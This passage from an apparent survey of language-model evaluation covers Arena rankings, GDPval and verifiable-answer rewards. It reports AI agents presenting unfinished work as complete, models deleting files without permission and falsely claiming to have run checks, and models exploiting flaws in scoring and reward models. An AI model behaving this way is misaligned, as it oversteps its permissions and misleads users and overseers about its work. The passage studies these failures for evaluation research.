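The new ranking is only partly objective. A program can count failed commands and invented tools, but the first three measures still depend on whether the user is satisfied. An agent that presents unfinished work as complete could do well on all three. Arena noticed agents doing this and called it "bluffing". It updated the measures in November 2026.

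Arena has also added checks that don't rely on users noticing a problem. Its *Product Changelog* (2026) lists a July ranking that takes factual accuracy into account and an October Alignment Index that measures unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of having finished a task. The first Alignment Index covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions, in which even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

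Human votes are still used where quality is a matter of taste. In October, Arena, the most prominent collection of human preferences, began asking users of its agents to choose between two images. But Arena no longer always waits for people to vote before ranking a new model. It trains a reward model, which is an automatic metric, on past votes and uses it to produce a provisional ranking in under an hour. It updates that ranking once enough people have voted.

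### Experts comparing professional work

Researchers still rely on blind human comparison for work that has no single correct answer and takes expertise to judge. The best-known example is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. It covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a financial spreadsheet. Experienced professionals completed each task, and other experts in the same occupation compared their work with the model's without knowing which was which.

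In the first results, the experts judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

These percentages count every tie as a full win for the model, so they would be lower under the usual rule of counting a tie as half a win. The benchmark avoids several weaknesses of earlier win rates because its baseline is paid work by experienced people and its judges know the field. However, it doesn't measure how serious the model's mistakes are when it loses.

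OpenAI built an automatic grader even for this benchmark. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader is therefore useful for quick tests during development, but the experts' own agreement rate also shows how often qualified people disagree about finished work.

### Answers a program can check

In mathematics and programming, researchers can often evaluate outputs without asking for human preferences. A program can compare a final answer with the correct one, or run the code and check whether it passes a set of tests. Two solutions that look completely different can both get full marks, which is impossible with BLEU when there is only one reference.

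Both surveys understate how common this kind of evaluation has become. Yang and colleagues excluded tasks whose answers a program can verify, because they were studying writing quality. Before that exclusion, their data included 708 papers on code generation. It also included 454 papers that used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 303 that used the CNN/DailyMail news summaries.

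Checkable answers have also replaced human preferences as a training reward for these tasks. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and use of a set format. The model's accuracy on a US mathematics contest for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The team avoided learned reward models for this training because the model being trained can learn to exploit their errors.

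However, a program checks only what someone has told it to check. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, and a correct final number can follow from faulty reasoning. Reiter cites evidence that models also exploit flaws in the scoring, and that some use clues in the wording to get high scores on questions about images they haven't seen.

A correct answer may also be of little use if people can't get it out of the model. Reiter describes a 2026 study by Bean and colleagues of how well language models answer health questions. The models did well when given a written description of the patient's situation or when talking to another language model playing the patient. They did much worse with real people, who often described their problems in a confused way. The study needed human participants to discover this, but as users of the system rather than judges of its answers.
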